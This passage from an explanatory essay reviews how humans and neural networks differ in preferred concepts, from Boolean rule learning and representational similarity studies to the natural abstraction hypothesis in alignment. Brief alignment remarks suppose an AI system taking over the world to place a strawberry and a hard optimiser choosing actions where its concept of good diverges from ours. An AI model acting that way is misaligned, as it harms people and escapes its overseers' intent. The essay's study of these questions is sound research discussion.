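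In *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016) used this dependence on the grammar to work out which operators people have. They told 1,596 people online that "wudsy" was a word in an alien language and showed them sets of one to five shapes. For each of up to 25 sets, participants marked which shapes were wudsy and then saw the right answers. The experiment used 108 rules, some Boolean (such as "circle or blue") and some that depended on the other shapes in the set (such as "the unique largest").

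The researchers fitted each grammar's probabilities to people's answers on one sequence of sets for each rule, then predicted the answers on another. For the Boolean rules, the best grammar explained 88% of the variation in people's answers. Its operators were AND, OR, NOT, "implies" and "if and only if" (the opposite of XOR). A grammar whose only operator was NAND ("not both") explained 84%, even though it needs "(a nand a) nand (b nand b)" to express "a or b". A version with no preference for short formulas explained 77%, and a model that compared new sets with remembered ones explained 55%.

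This is good evidence for some preference for short formulas, but it doesn't identify the grammar very precisely. The best-fitting grammar was significantly better than NAND, but not significantly better than AND, OR and NOT alone. Adding "if and only if" improved the predictions even though its fitted probability was low. That may resolve the problem with type VI, since people could have an operator like XOR but give it a low probability.

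### A second human order

The classic order doesn't hold for all people or all objects. Pape, Kurtz and Sayama (2014), in *Complexity Measures and Concept Learning*, describe another order: I, IV, III, V, II, VI. It appears in full when adults classify colours that differ in brightness, hue and saturation, which are hard to judge separately. Sensitivity predicts the same order, except that it ties III with IV and II with V.

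Children and monkeys show part of this pattern. Four rhesus monkeys found type II harder than types III to V. Children aged 3, 5 and 8 found type II the hardest of types I to IV, with no significant difference between III and IV.

Pape and colleagues explain both orders with one calculation. They add up the bits of uncertainty that remain about an object's group when a learner knows none, one, two and all three of its features. For type II, knowing no features or one feature leaves 1 bit. Knowing a and b leaves none, but either of the other two pairs leaves 1 bit, and knowing all three features leaves none. The total is therefore 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2 for a learner who always picks the most useful features, and 1 + 1 + 2/3 + 0, or about 2.67, for one who picks features at random. For type IV the total is 2.31 either way, because its three features are equally useful.

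Type II is easier than type IV for someone who can single out the right two features, and harder for someone who can't. Across the six types, the totals for the best features explained 83% of the variance in error rates when features were easy to separate, and the averages explained 97% when features weren't easy to separate. With only six points in each case, many other measures might fit just as well.

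Even when features are easy to separate, adults don't reliably find type II easier than types III to V. In experiments by Kurtz and colleagues, published in 2013, type II had no advantage unless the instructions encouraged people to look for rules or attend to particular features. Some people learned type II very quickly and others slowly, so the average depends on the mix of people in the sample. In *Learning Type I and Type II regularities*, participants had to predict the third in a series of decisions from the first two, and they did no better with a type II rule than with no rule.

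This makes the classic order look more like the result of a strategy than of a fixed prior. The strategy may depend on words, since people can easily name and rehearse "large" and "square" but not slight differences in saturation, and monkeys have no words. Piantadosi and colleagues have some evidence against this. Their participants described both "the unique tallest" and "one of the tallest" as "tallest", which suggests that they didn't store the rules as English sentences. But the participants may have written less than they knew. The experiments with colours don't settle the question either, because the features that are hard to separate are also hard to name.

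### Which types networks find easy

A single unit can compute types I and IV, but not the other four. In 1993, the psychologist John Kruschke reported that standard networks trained by gradient descent were too sensitive to this distinction and did not attend selectively to features as people do.

Kruschke had already designed a network, ALCOVE, that does learn selective attention. It stores the objects as hidden units, compares each new object with them, and learns how much each feature should count in the comparison. On type II it can learn to ignore the third feature, which leaves only four distinct objects to remember. On type IV every feature matters, so it can't simplify the task this way. Pape and colleagues list ALCOVE among the models that can account for both human orders. A small change to a network can therefore change which of types II and IV it learns more easily.

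Carcassi and Szymanik (2022), in *Neural Networks Track the Logical Complexity of Boolean Concepts*, trained small ReLU networks on all 65,536 Boolean functions of four features, 25 networks for each, and measured learning effort by the average loss during training. They also ranked the functions by the length of their shortest formula in each of 358 languages with different sets of operators. Functions with longer formulas generally took more effort to learn. The correlation was weaker for languages that included XOR or its negation, so an ordinary network's ranking looks more like the ranking in Feldman's language than the ranking in a language with parity built in.

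That agreement could come from a bias towards low sensitivity, such as Bhattamishra and colleagues found in transformers, rather than from the networks using formulas. Functions with high sensitivity tend to have long formulas in AND, OR and NOT, so such a bias would produce a similar correlation. Which of types II and IV a network learns first is a better test, because type II has the shorter formula and type IV has the lower sensitivity. A correlation over 65,536 functions can be high whichever of the two the network learns first.

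Meta-training can also give a network the human order of difficulty on the six types. *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (2024) meta-trained a network on concepts drawn from a rule-based prior. The network then showed the human trend, including the advantage for type II over type III at two settings of the prior. On another set of categories it matched people less well, explaining 56% of the variance in their final judgments, while the model from Goodman and colleagues explained 95%.

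In *Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models* (2024), the practice tasks came from a language model instead. A network trained on these tasks had learning curves similar to people's on the six types, but a comparison network did not. The network trained on these tasks also explained human choices better than a large language model did. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025), a later version of this work, takes the match as a sign that people are adapted to the statistics of everyday tasks. But a language model learns from human writing, so its tasks may also pass on people's existing preferences.

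### Language models and alien words

In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) gave language models the "wudsy" task. They replaced the shapes with phrases such as "medium blue rectangle" and put the correct labels for earlier sets in the prompt. On the last quarter of the objects for each Boolean rule, GPT-4 (OpenAI's 2023 model) was right 98.7% of the time, compared with 93.2% for people.

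The researchers then asked GPT-4 to state its rule before labelling each set. Its labels agreed with its stated rule 96.3% of the time, but after the last set its rule was equivalent to the true one for only 44.1% of the Boolean rules, compared with 82.4% for the Bayesian rule model. GPT-4 tended to string features together. For "blue or small", its final rule was "small triangle or rectangle". None of its rules was close to correct for the three XOR rules, which the Bayesian model expressed easily with "if and only if".

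Loo and colleagues suggest that people may also keep adding features to cover new examples and have no strong preference for short rules. Nobody knows what rules the human participants had in mind, because the earlier study's written descriptions were too vague to analyse.

They also fine-tuned Gemma, a 7-billion-parameter model from Google, on people's answers. On new sequences of objects, it explained 84.8% of the variance in human answers to all the rules, significantly more than the Bayesian model. When they instead tuned Gemma on the correct answers, it got 92.7% of its final labels right but explained only 57.6% of the variance in human answers. Much of its resemblance to people therefore came from the human data, and the experiment doesn't show that it shared their preferences before tuning. The tuning carried over to 20 rules that were left out of the tuning but shared parts with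 the rules in it. It made almost no difference on two rules about whether a shape had the minority or the majority colour, because none of the tuning rules used those ideas.

*In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) reports that GPT-4 preferred the simpler of two rules. Its examples were labelled bit strings that fitted both "copy the first bit" and "majority of three particular bits". On new strings where the rules disagreed, GPT-4 copied the first bit. When the examples fitted only the majority rule, it switched to that. Copying one bit has a shorter formula and lower sensitivity than taking a majority, so this result fits either description language.

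### Regular shapes and impossible languages

Some researchers look for preferences that only humans have. Mathias Sablé-Meyer and colleagues (2021) asked people and baboons to pick out the one of six four-sided shapes that had a corner out of place. People did much better when the other five shapes were squares or rectangles than when they were irregular. This held for French adults, French preschoolers and adults in Namibia with little schooling in geometry. Baboons showed no such advantage. Convolutional networks trained to recognise objects predicted the baboons' errors well, but predicting people's errors required a model that listed properties such as right angles and parallel sides.

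This fits the idea that people describe shapes in a language with geometric terms. But the networks had learned to label objects in photographs, which they can do well using texture and local detail, so the experiment compares different training as well as architectures.

In a similar comparison for grammar, Julie Kallini and colleagues (2024) trained copies of GPT-2 on English and on "impossible" languages, made by altering English in ways that no human language is thought to allow. Some versions shuffled the words, and another placed a verb's ending a fixed number of words after the verb. GPT-2 learned ordinary English more easily. The verb-ending version is the fairer test, because shuffling can make the next word harder to predict, which could hurt even a learner with no preference for human languages.

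Imry Ziv and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025 with more languages and more kinds of alteration. In most cases GPT-2 learned the altered language as easily as the original, and its learning curves did not reliably separate possible languages from impossible ones. It is also uncertain whether people would fail to learn an impossible language. Nobody can raise a child on one to find out, so the claim rests mostly on the absence of certain patterns from the world's languages.

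## Whether separately trained models form the same representations

Most of the experiments so far counted two networks as alike if they gave the same answers, but networks can reach the same answers in different ways. To compare how they do it, researchers look at representations, the lists of numbers that a layer produces for each input. They compare how the inputs relate to one another in each network's representations. Matching the lists number by number doesn't work, because networks differ in width and can store the same information in different positions in the list.

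### Counting shared neighbours

One common measure checks whether two models agree on which items are most alike:

1. Give both models the same n items, such as 1,000 photographs, and record each model's representation of every item.
2. For each item, list the k other items with the closest representations, once for each model.
3. Count the items that appear on both lists and divide by k.
4. Average the result over all n items.

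Suppose k is 3 and the item is a photograph of a beach. If one model's nearest neighbours are a harbour, a lake and a desert, and the other's are a harbour, a lake and a ski slope, the score for this item is 2/3. Unrelated models score k/(n − 1) on average. To compare an image model with a language model, researchers use captioned pictures, giving the image model the picture and the language model the caption.

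### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks with different designs, data and training objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which people see only the shadows of real objects.

The first comparison covered 78 vision models, using 1,000 photographs and k = 10. Models that did well on most of 19 other visual tasks had representations that were more alike than those of weaker models. Of the 78 models, 61 were ResNets in two sizes and 17 were vision transformers. Their training data and objectives also varied, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

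Huh and colleagues then compared vision models with language models on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, taking the score of the best-matching pair of layers. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its representations matched those of the vision models. The highest score was about 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, around 16 times the chance level. They leave open whether this is weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise. All the models in this test were transformers, so it compared similar architectures trained on very different data.

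"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (Huh et al., 2024) suggests that broader training, larger models and a shared simplicity bias all contribute to convergence. Fewer representations work for a hundred tasks than for ten. A larger model can express more representations, so the best one is more likely to be among them. A very large model could also fit the data in needlessly complicated ways, but a bias towards simple solutions would rule most of these out.

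They also prove convergence in an idealised world where each event has exactly one image and one text. The learner's task is to judge whether two observations occurred close together in time. With enough data and successful training, the similarity between its representations of a and b becomes

log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))],

plus a constant. Here P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together, and P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities. Swapping every image for its text leaves these probabilities unchanged, so an image learner and a text learner end up with the same similarities. Architecture plays no part in the result because the proof assumes that the learner reaches the best solution. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes similar results for other training objectives, which also apply to the best possible solution.

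Simplicity can explain why separately trained models form the same representations only if the same functions are simple for different networks. Huh (2024), in *Parsimonious Principles of Deep Neural Networks*, trained ReLU networks of different depths to reproduce linear functions. Shallow networks fitted them all perfectly, but deep ones had difficulty fitting functions of high rank. This supports a bias towards low-rank solutions, but the strength of that bias depended on depth, which is part of the architecture.

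### How scores depend on the measure

Another popular measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), uses the similarities between all pairs of items, not just close neighbours. Huh and colleagues found only a very weak trend when they first tried CKA. They preferred to count neighbours, partly because it may not matter whether two models give the same similarity for very different items, such as an orange and Bill Gates.

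*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger models can get higher similarity scores without being any more alike. With a fixed number of items, wider representations have higher CKA scores even when they are unrelated. Depth also raises scores, because researchers usually report the best match between a layer of one model and a layer of the other. A model with 24 layers and one with 32 have 768 such pairs, and the best of 768 chance scores is higher than a typical one.

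Their correction shuffles the captions, so that each picture has a random caption, and repeats the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers, many times. This gives a threshold τ that unrelated data exceed only 5% of the time. A raw score s becomes (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ. For example, a raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes about 0.14.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA scores and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are converging on which items are close together, but not on the distances between them.

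### How scores depend on the sample

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) questions even that conclusion, because two models can pick the same neighbour when a small collection contains nothing closer. If the collection has only a few cars, both models may match one car with another. With millions of pictures, the vision model may find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make.

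With ten neighbours, the score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 on 1,024 items to 0.008 on 15 million. Pairs of models of the same kind, such as two vision models or two sizes of one language model, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. The score for vision and language held steady when the number of neighbours was set to 1% of the collection's size. But 1% of 15 million is 150,000 neighbours, so this shows agreement only on broad categories. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so the agreement Gröger's group found may be equally broad.

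Koepke and colleagues also tested whether better language models still agree more with vision models. Across 55 language models, the newer ones did not follow this 2024 trend when ability was measured by reasoning and knowledge tests. The trend partly continued when ability was measured by tests closer to predicting text.

Missing detail in the captions explains some of the gap between vision and language models. Longer captions raised agreement, but only up to 100 to 250 words. Even then, the correlation between a vision model's distances and a language model's was only 51% to 58% of the correlation between two vision models. Six language models agreed almost perfectly on which items within a category were most alike. Vision models and language models therefore each represent fine detail consistently, but differently from each other.

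### Clocks and pizzas

Small networks allow closer comparisons because researchers can work out the algorithm each one uses. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add numbers modulo 59. Networks that got every sum right seemed to use different methods.

Many of the networks placed the numbers around circles. The "clock" method adds angles, as in the earlier example of addition modulo 113. On a 12-hour clock face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. These angles add up to 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, the position of 1. Adding angles requires multiplying numbers from the two inputs, which attention can do.

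The "pizza" method takes the midpoint between the two positions. For 10 and 3, the midpoint lies inside the circle at 15°, and doubling that angle gives 30° again. The network only has to work out which slice of the circle contains the midpoint, and ReLU units can do that without multiplication. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, but the sums are 8 and 10. Networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. A pizza network got 32.8% of the sums right when the researchers kept only one of its circles, and 91.4% when they kept three.

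A transformer with ordinary attention appeared to use the clock algorithm, while one whose attention was fixed and equal for all positions used the pizza. When Zhong's team blended the two kinds of attention, the networks switched sharply from pizza to clock as the share of ordinary attention rose. Wider networks needed a larger share to switch.

Many networks fitted neither description. Under Zhong and colleagues' strict test, only 34% of the successful one-layer transformers and about 6% of the successful four-layer ones had circular representations. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), however, calls the circular arrangement a robust regularity across studies of modular addition.

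### A common scheme beneath the algorithms

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the clock and pizza networks differ. They studied all the units that respond to one circle together, including units from two networks that Zhong's team had published. In both published networks, the signals entering these units after attention formed a filled disc of midpoints, as the pizza method predicts, rather than the circle expected of a true clock network. Across hundreds of training runs, the two kinds of attention gave nearly identical results.

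The way a network combined its inputs did make a difference. A fully connected network that added the representations of the two numbers also formed a disc. One that placed them side by side formed a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, which keeps the two positions separate. The disc is a flattened torus, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat both as versions of one scheme. Flattening loses the order of the inputs, though, so 3 + 10 and 10 + 3 share a point on the disc but not on the torus.

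McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, propose that the networks share a more abstract scheme based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, if a sum modulo 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In the networks, the units for each circle narrow the answer to a set of candidates, and combining several circles identifies the right one. The researchers found this pattern in fully connected networks and transformers with one to four layers.

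So whether two networks use the same algorithm depends partly on how detailed the description of the algorithm is. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) reached a similar conclusion for a wider family of tasks. Different architectures consistently used one general algorithm, but their particular representations varied considerably, even between random initializations of the same architecture.

### Transformers and Mamba

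*Towards Universality* (2024) extends this kind of comparison to language models, comparing transformers with Mamba, a recurrent design that carries a fixed-size state through the text. It uses sparse autoencoders, extra networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features respond to something recognisable, so researchers can look for matching features in the two models. The study found that Mamba's circuits, the groups of parts that carry out a computation together, are analogous in structure to those in transformers, with some differences.

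This is more direct evidence about architecture than the comparison of vision and language transformers, because attention and recurrence move information through a text in different ways. But a sparse autoencoder is also a description language, one that favours descriptions with few active features, so using the same kind on both models may make them look more alike than they are.

### Other reasons for agreement

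Models can form similar representations because they trained on the same data. Many large language models train on Wikipedia and parts of Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, tested the effect of shared data by training pairs of small models on datasets with a controlled amount of overlap. In most cases, the more examples the two datasets shared, the higher the models' CKA score.

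Another experiment tested the effect of sharing a task, using pictures that contained both a coloured shape and a digit. Two models trained on the same pictures, one to name the shape and the other to name the digit. Adding more shared labels made their representations more alike. Both models in every pair had the same architecture, so width and depth can't explain these trends, but the experiments provide no evidence about differences between architectures.

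Current models also share training methods and many of their components. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often aim for human-like systems and choose designs that suit the available hardware. Either habit could make models converge even if other good representations exist.

A high score can also hide differences. An average of 0.95 can mean perfect agreement on 95% of the items and none on the other 5%, which could be the rare cases. The sample may also leave out unfamiliar inputs. CKA gives most of its weight to a few broad patterns. When Koepke and colleagues compared vision and language models on ImageNet, three patterns accounted for 80% of the weight. The correlation between the models' distances was 0.75 for those three patterns and 0.55 for all the patterns together.

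Even perfect agreement between models wouldn't determine what their representations are about, as *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues. Suppose wolves always appear on snow in the test photographs and dogs never do. A model that detects wolves and one that detects snow could group the pictures the same way, and only a photograph that breaks the pattern, such as a wolf on grass, would reveal the difference. Shape and texture pose the same problem in ordinary photographs because they usually occur together.

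### Separating the causes

To separate these explanations, researchers could train networks from scratch and change one factor at a time. Three architectures (a transformer, a recurrent network and a convolutional network), two unrelated sources of data, two training objectives and five random starts for each combination would require 60 networks. Agreement between networks that differ only in their random start would provide a baseline. The researchers could then compare how far agreement falls below it when only the architecture changes and when only the data changes. Repeating the experiment with more data would show whether the effect of architecture fades.

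The networks would have to perform about equally well, since better models tend to agree more. The alignment scores would also need a correction for width and depth. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that alignment also depends on the data used for the comparison, so every pair of networks should get the same test items. These should include unfamiliar cases, such as a cat with elephant skin.

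Comparing ReLU networks with sine networks, which can have a high preferred complexity, would test the simplicity explanation. If a shared simplicity bias causes much of the agreement, sine networks should agree less with ReLU networks than ReLU networks agree with one another, even when all are trained on the same data.

Researchers can also stitch two networks together, connecting the first half of one to the second half of the other through a simple learned map, and check whether the combination still works. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) did this with models that predict how a scene will change. Several of the combinations could still plan actions, but the paper also found limits related to architecture.

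## What architecture-specific biases imply for the natural abstraction hypothesis

When separately trained models agree, the cause could be the world they describe or the similarities between the models. The natural abstraction hypothesis puts most of the weight on the world. John Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, divides it into three claims:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a short summary contains all the information that matters far away.
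- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: a wide variety of learners form approximately the same summaries.

A gear contains a huge number of atoms, but one number, its angle, is enough to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do. Another of Wentworth's examples is a box of bouncing balls, which behaves like a gas. Any uncertainty about a ball's position grows with every collision, until the only useful information left is the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box, which collisions can't change. A learner of any architecture needs these quantities to predict the box's later behaviour.

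One early test used a simulated network of randomly connected variables. According to a comment on Wentworth's post, two distant regions, each with 110 variables, shared only about 3 to 10 dimensions of information, depending on how one counts. This supports abstractability in one artificial system, but it is not evidence for human-compatibility, because people have no concepts for the parts of a random network.

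### Why alignment researchers care

People care about trees, cars and other people, not about the positions of particles. *Convergence of abstractions*, a description of one group's research plans, argues that this matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, for two reasons. First, a system can only pursue human values if it represents them precisely enough, which probably requires the concepts people use to state them. Second, researchers who want to understand a trained network have to translate its internal activity into concepts they already have. Both tasks would be easier if networks formed human concepts on their own.

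They would not be finished, though. Wentworth uses the example of an AI system told to put a strawberry on a plate. With the right concept of a strawberry, it would produce a real one rather than a lookalike, but it might still take over the world to do it. Some concepts are also less likely to be natural than others. A commenter on the same post expects "tree" to depend mostly on trees, but "justice" to depend on human social instincts and their evolutionary history.

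### The argument from description languages

Architecture-specific biases suggest an argument against convergence:

1. A learner's concepts are those that compress its data well, meaning that they shorten its description of the data.
2. How well a concept compresses the data depends on the description language.
3. Different architectures are different description languages.
4. So different architectures may form different concepts from the same data.

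The modulo-19 example illustrates the second premise, and the opposite preferences of LSTMs and transformers on parity support the third, at least for small networks. The first premise is less certain, since a learner might keep a concept because it helps with a goal or because its training text has a word for it.

This argument shows only that architectures may form different concepts. To show that they will, we would also have to show that the differences between their description languages are large compared with the evidence in the data.

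### A game with 36 pixels

*Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) argues more broadly that learners share concepts almost entirely because they are alike. To share them, learners need similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals. If the hypothesis requires all of these, it comes close to the trivial claim that identical learners form identical concepts.

The main example is a game on a six-by-six grid of black and white pixels. The player moves a cursor, flips pixels, and scores a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white one in the bottom half. One program that plays perfectly has 72 rules, one for each pixel in each colour. A shorter program needs four, one for each colour in each half. Only the shorter program uses the concept "top half", so a learner that doesn't favour short programs may never form it. If the game instead rewards white pixels on the rim and black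 ones in the middle, a learner that favours short programs will form the concepts "rim" and "middle".

Suppose a learner's description language numbers the same board's pixels row by row and defines regions by ranges of numbers. The top half is then 1 to 18, but the rim takes five ranges. If another learner's language numbers the pixels in a spiral from the outside in, the rim is 1 to 20 and the top half takes three ranges. Without a score to guide them, the two learners would tend to divide the board differently. Once the score rewards the top half, both need that concept, but the second learner needs four more numbers than the first to describe it, or about 20 bits.

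In a reply to the post, Wentworth rejects most of its conditions. People can't see ultraviolet light or radio waves, but both became useful concepts as human abilities grew. Learners with different constraints and goals should also converge, and Wentworth says that finding they don't would be one of the clearest ways to falsify the hypothesis. The learners do need mostly the same environment, and their goals must reward general-purpose abilities. A system could avoid natural abstractions, for example by simulating every particle, but only with exponentially more computing power or data. Another commenter points out that two players using different scoring rules on the same board would each need the other's concepts to predict the other's moves.

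This reply limits the hypothesis to highly capable learners. It is then not a counterexample if parity is simpler for some small networks than for others. But the hypothesis also becomes harder to test, because researchers understand small networks best.

### Human data and human scales

According to a newer criticism, current models do converge, though only weakly between vision and language, but this may be because their training data has a common human source. The models learn from photographs that people chose to take and text that people chose to write, and even the cameras record the wavelengths that human eyes can see. A model trained only on simulations of galaxies or quantum systems might form concepts with no human counterpart. Combining every existing dataset would broaden the sample, but people would still have selected the data.

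Some critics go further and argue that even the concepts in the gas example depend on the observer. To define a gas's entropy in classical physics, physicists divide its possible states into cells and count the cells. Classical physics doesn't fix the size of a cell, but for a fixed number of molecules, changing the size adds the same amount to the entropy of every state. Temperature depends only on how entropy changes with energy, so it stays the same. The choice of cell size is therefore much like the choice of a universal computer, which shifts complexities by a limited amount. The choice of which large-scale quantities to track is a more serious form of dependence on the observer.

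### How much data it takes to agree

The main reply to the language argument is that the environment and the data mostly determine which concepts a learner adopts. Suppose learners A and B both update by Bayes' rule. A's prior favours concept 1 by 40 bits, or odds of about a trillion to one. B's favours concept 2 by 25 bits, or about 34 million to one. The data favour concept 1 by an average of 0.1 bit per example, so concept 1 typically gives each example about 7% more probability than concept 2.

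| Examples seen | A's preference | B's preference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Concept 1 by 40 bits | Concept 2 by 25 bits |
| 250 | Concept 1 by 65 bits | None |
| 350 | Concept 1 by 75 bits | Concept 1 by 10 bits |
| 1,000 | Concept 1 by 140 bits | Concept 1 by 75 bits |

B favours neither concept after 250 examples, and after 350 it favours concept 1 by about 1,000 to 1. The difference between the two learners' languages keeps them 65 bits apart throughout, but with enough data it no longer affects which concept each learner uses.

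If each example provides 0.1 bit of evidence, 2,000 examples offset a translation constant of 200 bits, and large language models train on trillions of tokens. Neth (2022) notes in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that Solomonoff priors based on different universal computers converge as data accumulate. But computable approximations to those priors don't always converge, and every real network is computable. A network of fixed size may also be unable to express a concept, however much data it trains on.

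If both concepts predict the data equally well, A will keep favouring concept 1 by 40 bits and B will keep favouring concept 2 by 25 bits, however much data they see. If the predictions differ on only one example in a million, and each such example provides one bit of evidence for concept 1, B still needs about 25 million examples to stop favouring concept 2. Shape and texture were similarly hard to separate using ordinary photographs, because they gave nearly the same predictions. A learner that can run experiments has an advantage because it can look for cases where the predictions differ instead of waiting for them.

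### A limited set of concepts

Wentworth has another reply, which doesn't depend on the amount of data. In the discussion of the 2021 post, he claims that natural abstractions form an approximately discrete set. A learner's needs and experience determine which of them it uses, but not which exist. People on a tropical island may have no concept of snow, but if they form one, it won't be a slight variation on everyone else's.

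The evidence for the hypothesis is that people can learn a word from a few examples. Ten yes-or-no examples can distinguish at most 1,024 possible meanings, so the learner must have ruled out nearly all the others beforehand. Wentworth's explanation is that the world contains few natural candidates for a word's meaning. But people also have very similar brains, and a shared description language would rule out the same meanings, so word learning among humans can't distinguish between these explanations.

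Wentworth compares concepts to clusters of points on a graph. If six clusters are arranged in two rows of three, one algorithm may find all six, another the two rows, and another the three columns, but they won't find a continuous range of groupings in between. This makes translation easy, since picking one of four groupings takes only two bits and picking one of a million takes about 20. Two learners may still pick different groupings, though, and a description language could determine whether a learner finds rows or columns.

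Differences between human cultures suggest that several groupings can be useful. A commenter gives the example of traditional Polynesian navigators, who imagine a third island while sailing between two others and track its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists took this island for an emergency refuge, although it was sometimes entirely imaginary. The navigators and the anthropologists had the same kind of brain, so their tools and tasks must explain the difference. (People also find different rules simple depending on how easily they can separate an object's features.)

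Another commenter therefore distinguishes a "unique" version of the hypothesis, in which everyone ends up with the same abstractions, from a "useful" version, in which many abstractions work. The useful version could be enough for alignment if an AI system learned so many concepts that ours were among them. Researchers would then have to find ours.

Defenders can also reject the argument's first premise, as Wentworth and Lorell (2025) do in *Natural Latents*. They define a natural concept without using compression, as a summary that can be worked out from any one part of a system and that accounts for everything the parts have in common. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* adapts this definition to learners that compress their data, but it states the result for one given Turing machine, so the choice of language matters again.

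### Convergence as in evolution

Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs have similar bodies, despite having very different ancestors, because all of them had to swim fast without wasting energy. Their shape also depends on having a backbone. Squid hunt in the same water without one and look very different.

The convergent abstraction hypothesis, a middle view put forward in 2026, holds that learners with similar data, pressures and designs will form similar concepts, but that the agreement may disappear when one of these changes. Some concepts should be more widely shared than others. Any capable learner in our universe would probably find arithmetic and the idea of lasting objects useful. One that acts at human scale would also need something like "liquid" and "container", while "money" and "promise" might require contact with people or their writing.

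An image classifier's agreement with people can depend on its design. A standard classifier agrees with people about ordinary photographs, but a change too small for a person to notice can make it label an apple a toaster. Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan built classifiers that process each image at several resolutions at once. In the attacks they tried, the changes that fooled these classifiers often made sense to people. For example, one attack turned a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark outline and leaving the white areas as snow. On the middle view, networks converge on a human-like concept of a mountain, but only if their design makes them treat an image consistently at different scales.

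Both hypotheses predict that today's models will agree, because they have similar designs and data. Pretraining on the same material can also make models with different designs more alike. To tell the hypotheses apart, researchers would have to change the design or the training pressures substantially while keeping the environment the same.

Whether an AI system learns the same concepts as we do matters most for concepts such as good behaviour. Suppose its concept of a good action differs from ours for one action in a million. A check of 1,000 randomly chosen actions has only a 0.1% chance of finding a difference. But a system that searches a billion actions for the one it rates highest will consider about 1,000 on which the concepts disagree, and it will choose one of these if it rates that action highest. Close agreement on ordinary cases is therefore much less reassuring when a system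 optimises hard.

### What the dispute turns on

The implications for the hypothesis depend partly on the size of the constants. The 65 bits in the example are trivial, as are the few hundred bits between small universal languages, but gaps between real architectures can be far larger. For a detector of one small image pattern, the gap between the convolutional and fully connected solutions was about 1.1 million bits. At 0.1 bit per example, making up that gap would take about 11 million examples. Nobody has measured the gap for a concept like "tree" in two large models.

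People also disagree about how often real data fit several concepts equally well, as data from the artificial tasks in training experiments do by design. This is more likely when the concepts differ only in situations that are rare or have never occurred.

The last key question is what makes two concepts the same. If they only need to make the same predictions, a few hundred informative examples may be enough, as they were for A and B. Wentworth sets a stricter standard, under which the hypothesis concerns the structures that systems use internally. By that standard, two networks can agree on every answer and still have different concepts, as the clock and pizza methods for modular addition might suggest.

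Wentworth and Lorell prove that if two learners make the same predictions and divide their observations into the same parts, then one learner's natural concept is a function of the other's internal variables, provided those variables account for everything the parts have in common. Architecture could affect whether the learners agree on either the predictions or the parts. A convolutional network, for instance, has a built-in division into patches that a fully connected network lacks. Some systems also have no natural concepts in this sense.

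Even when the theorem applies, it doesn't guarantee that the function is easy to compute. An encrypted file also determines the original text, but that is little help to someone without the key. Researchers who want to find the concept "tree" inside an AI system and use it to specify a goal need a translation they can compute in practice.
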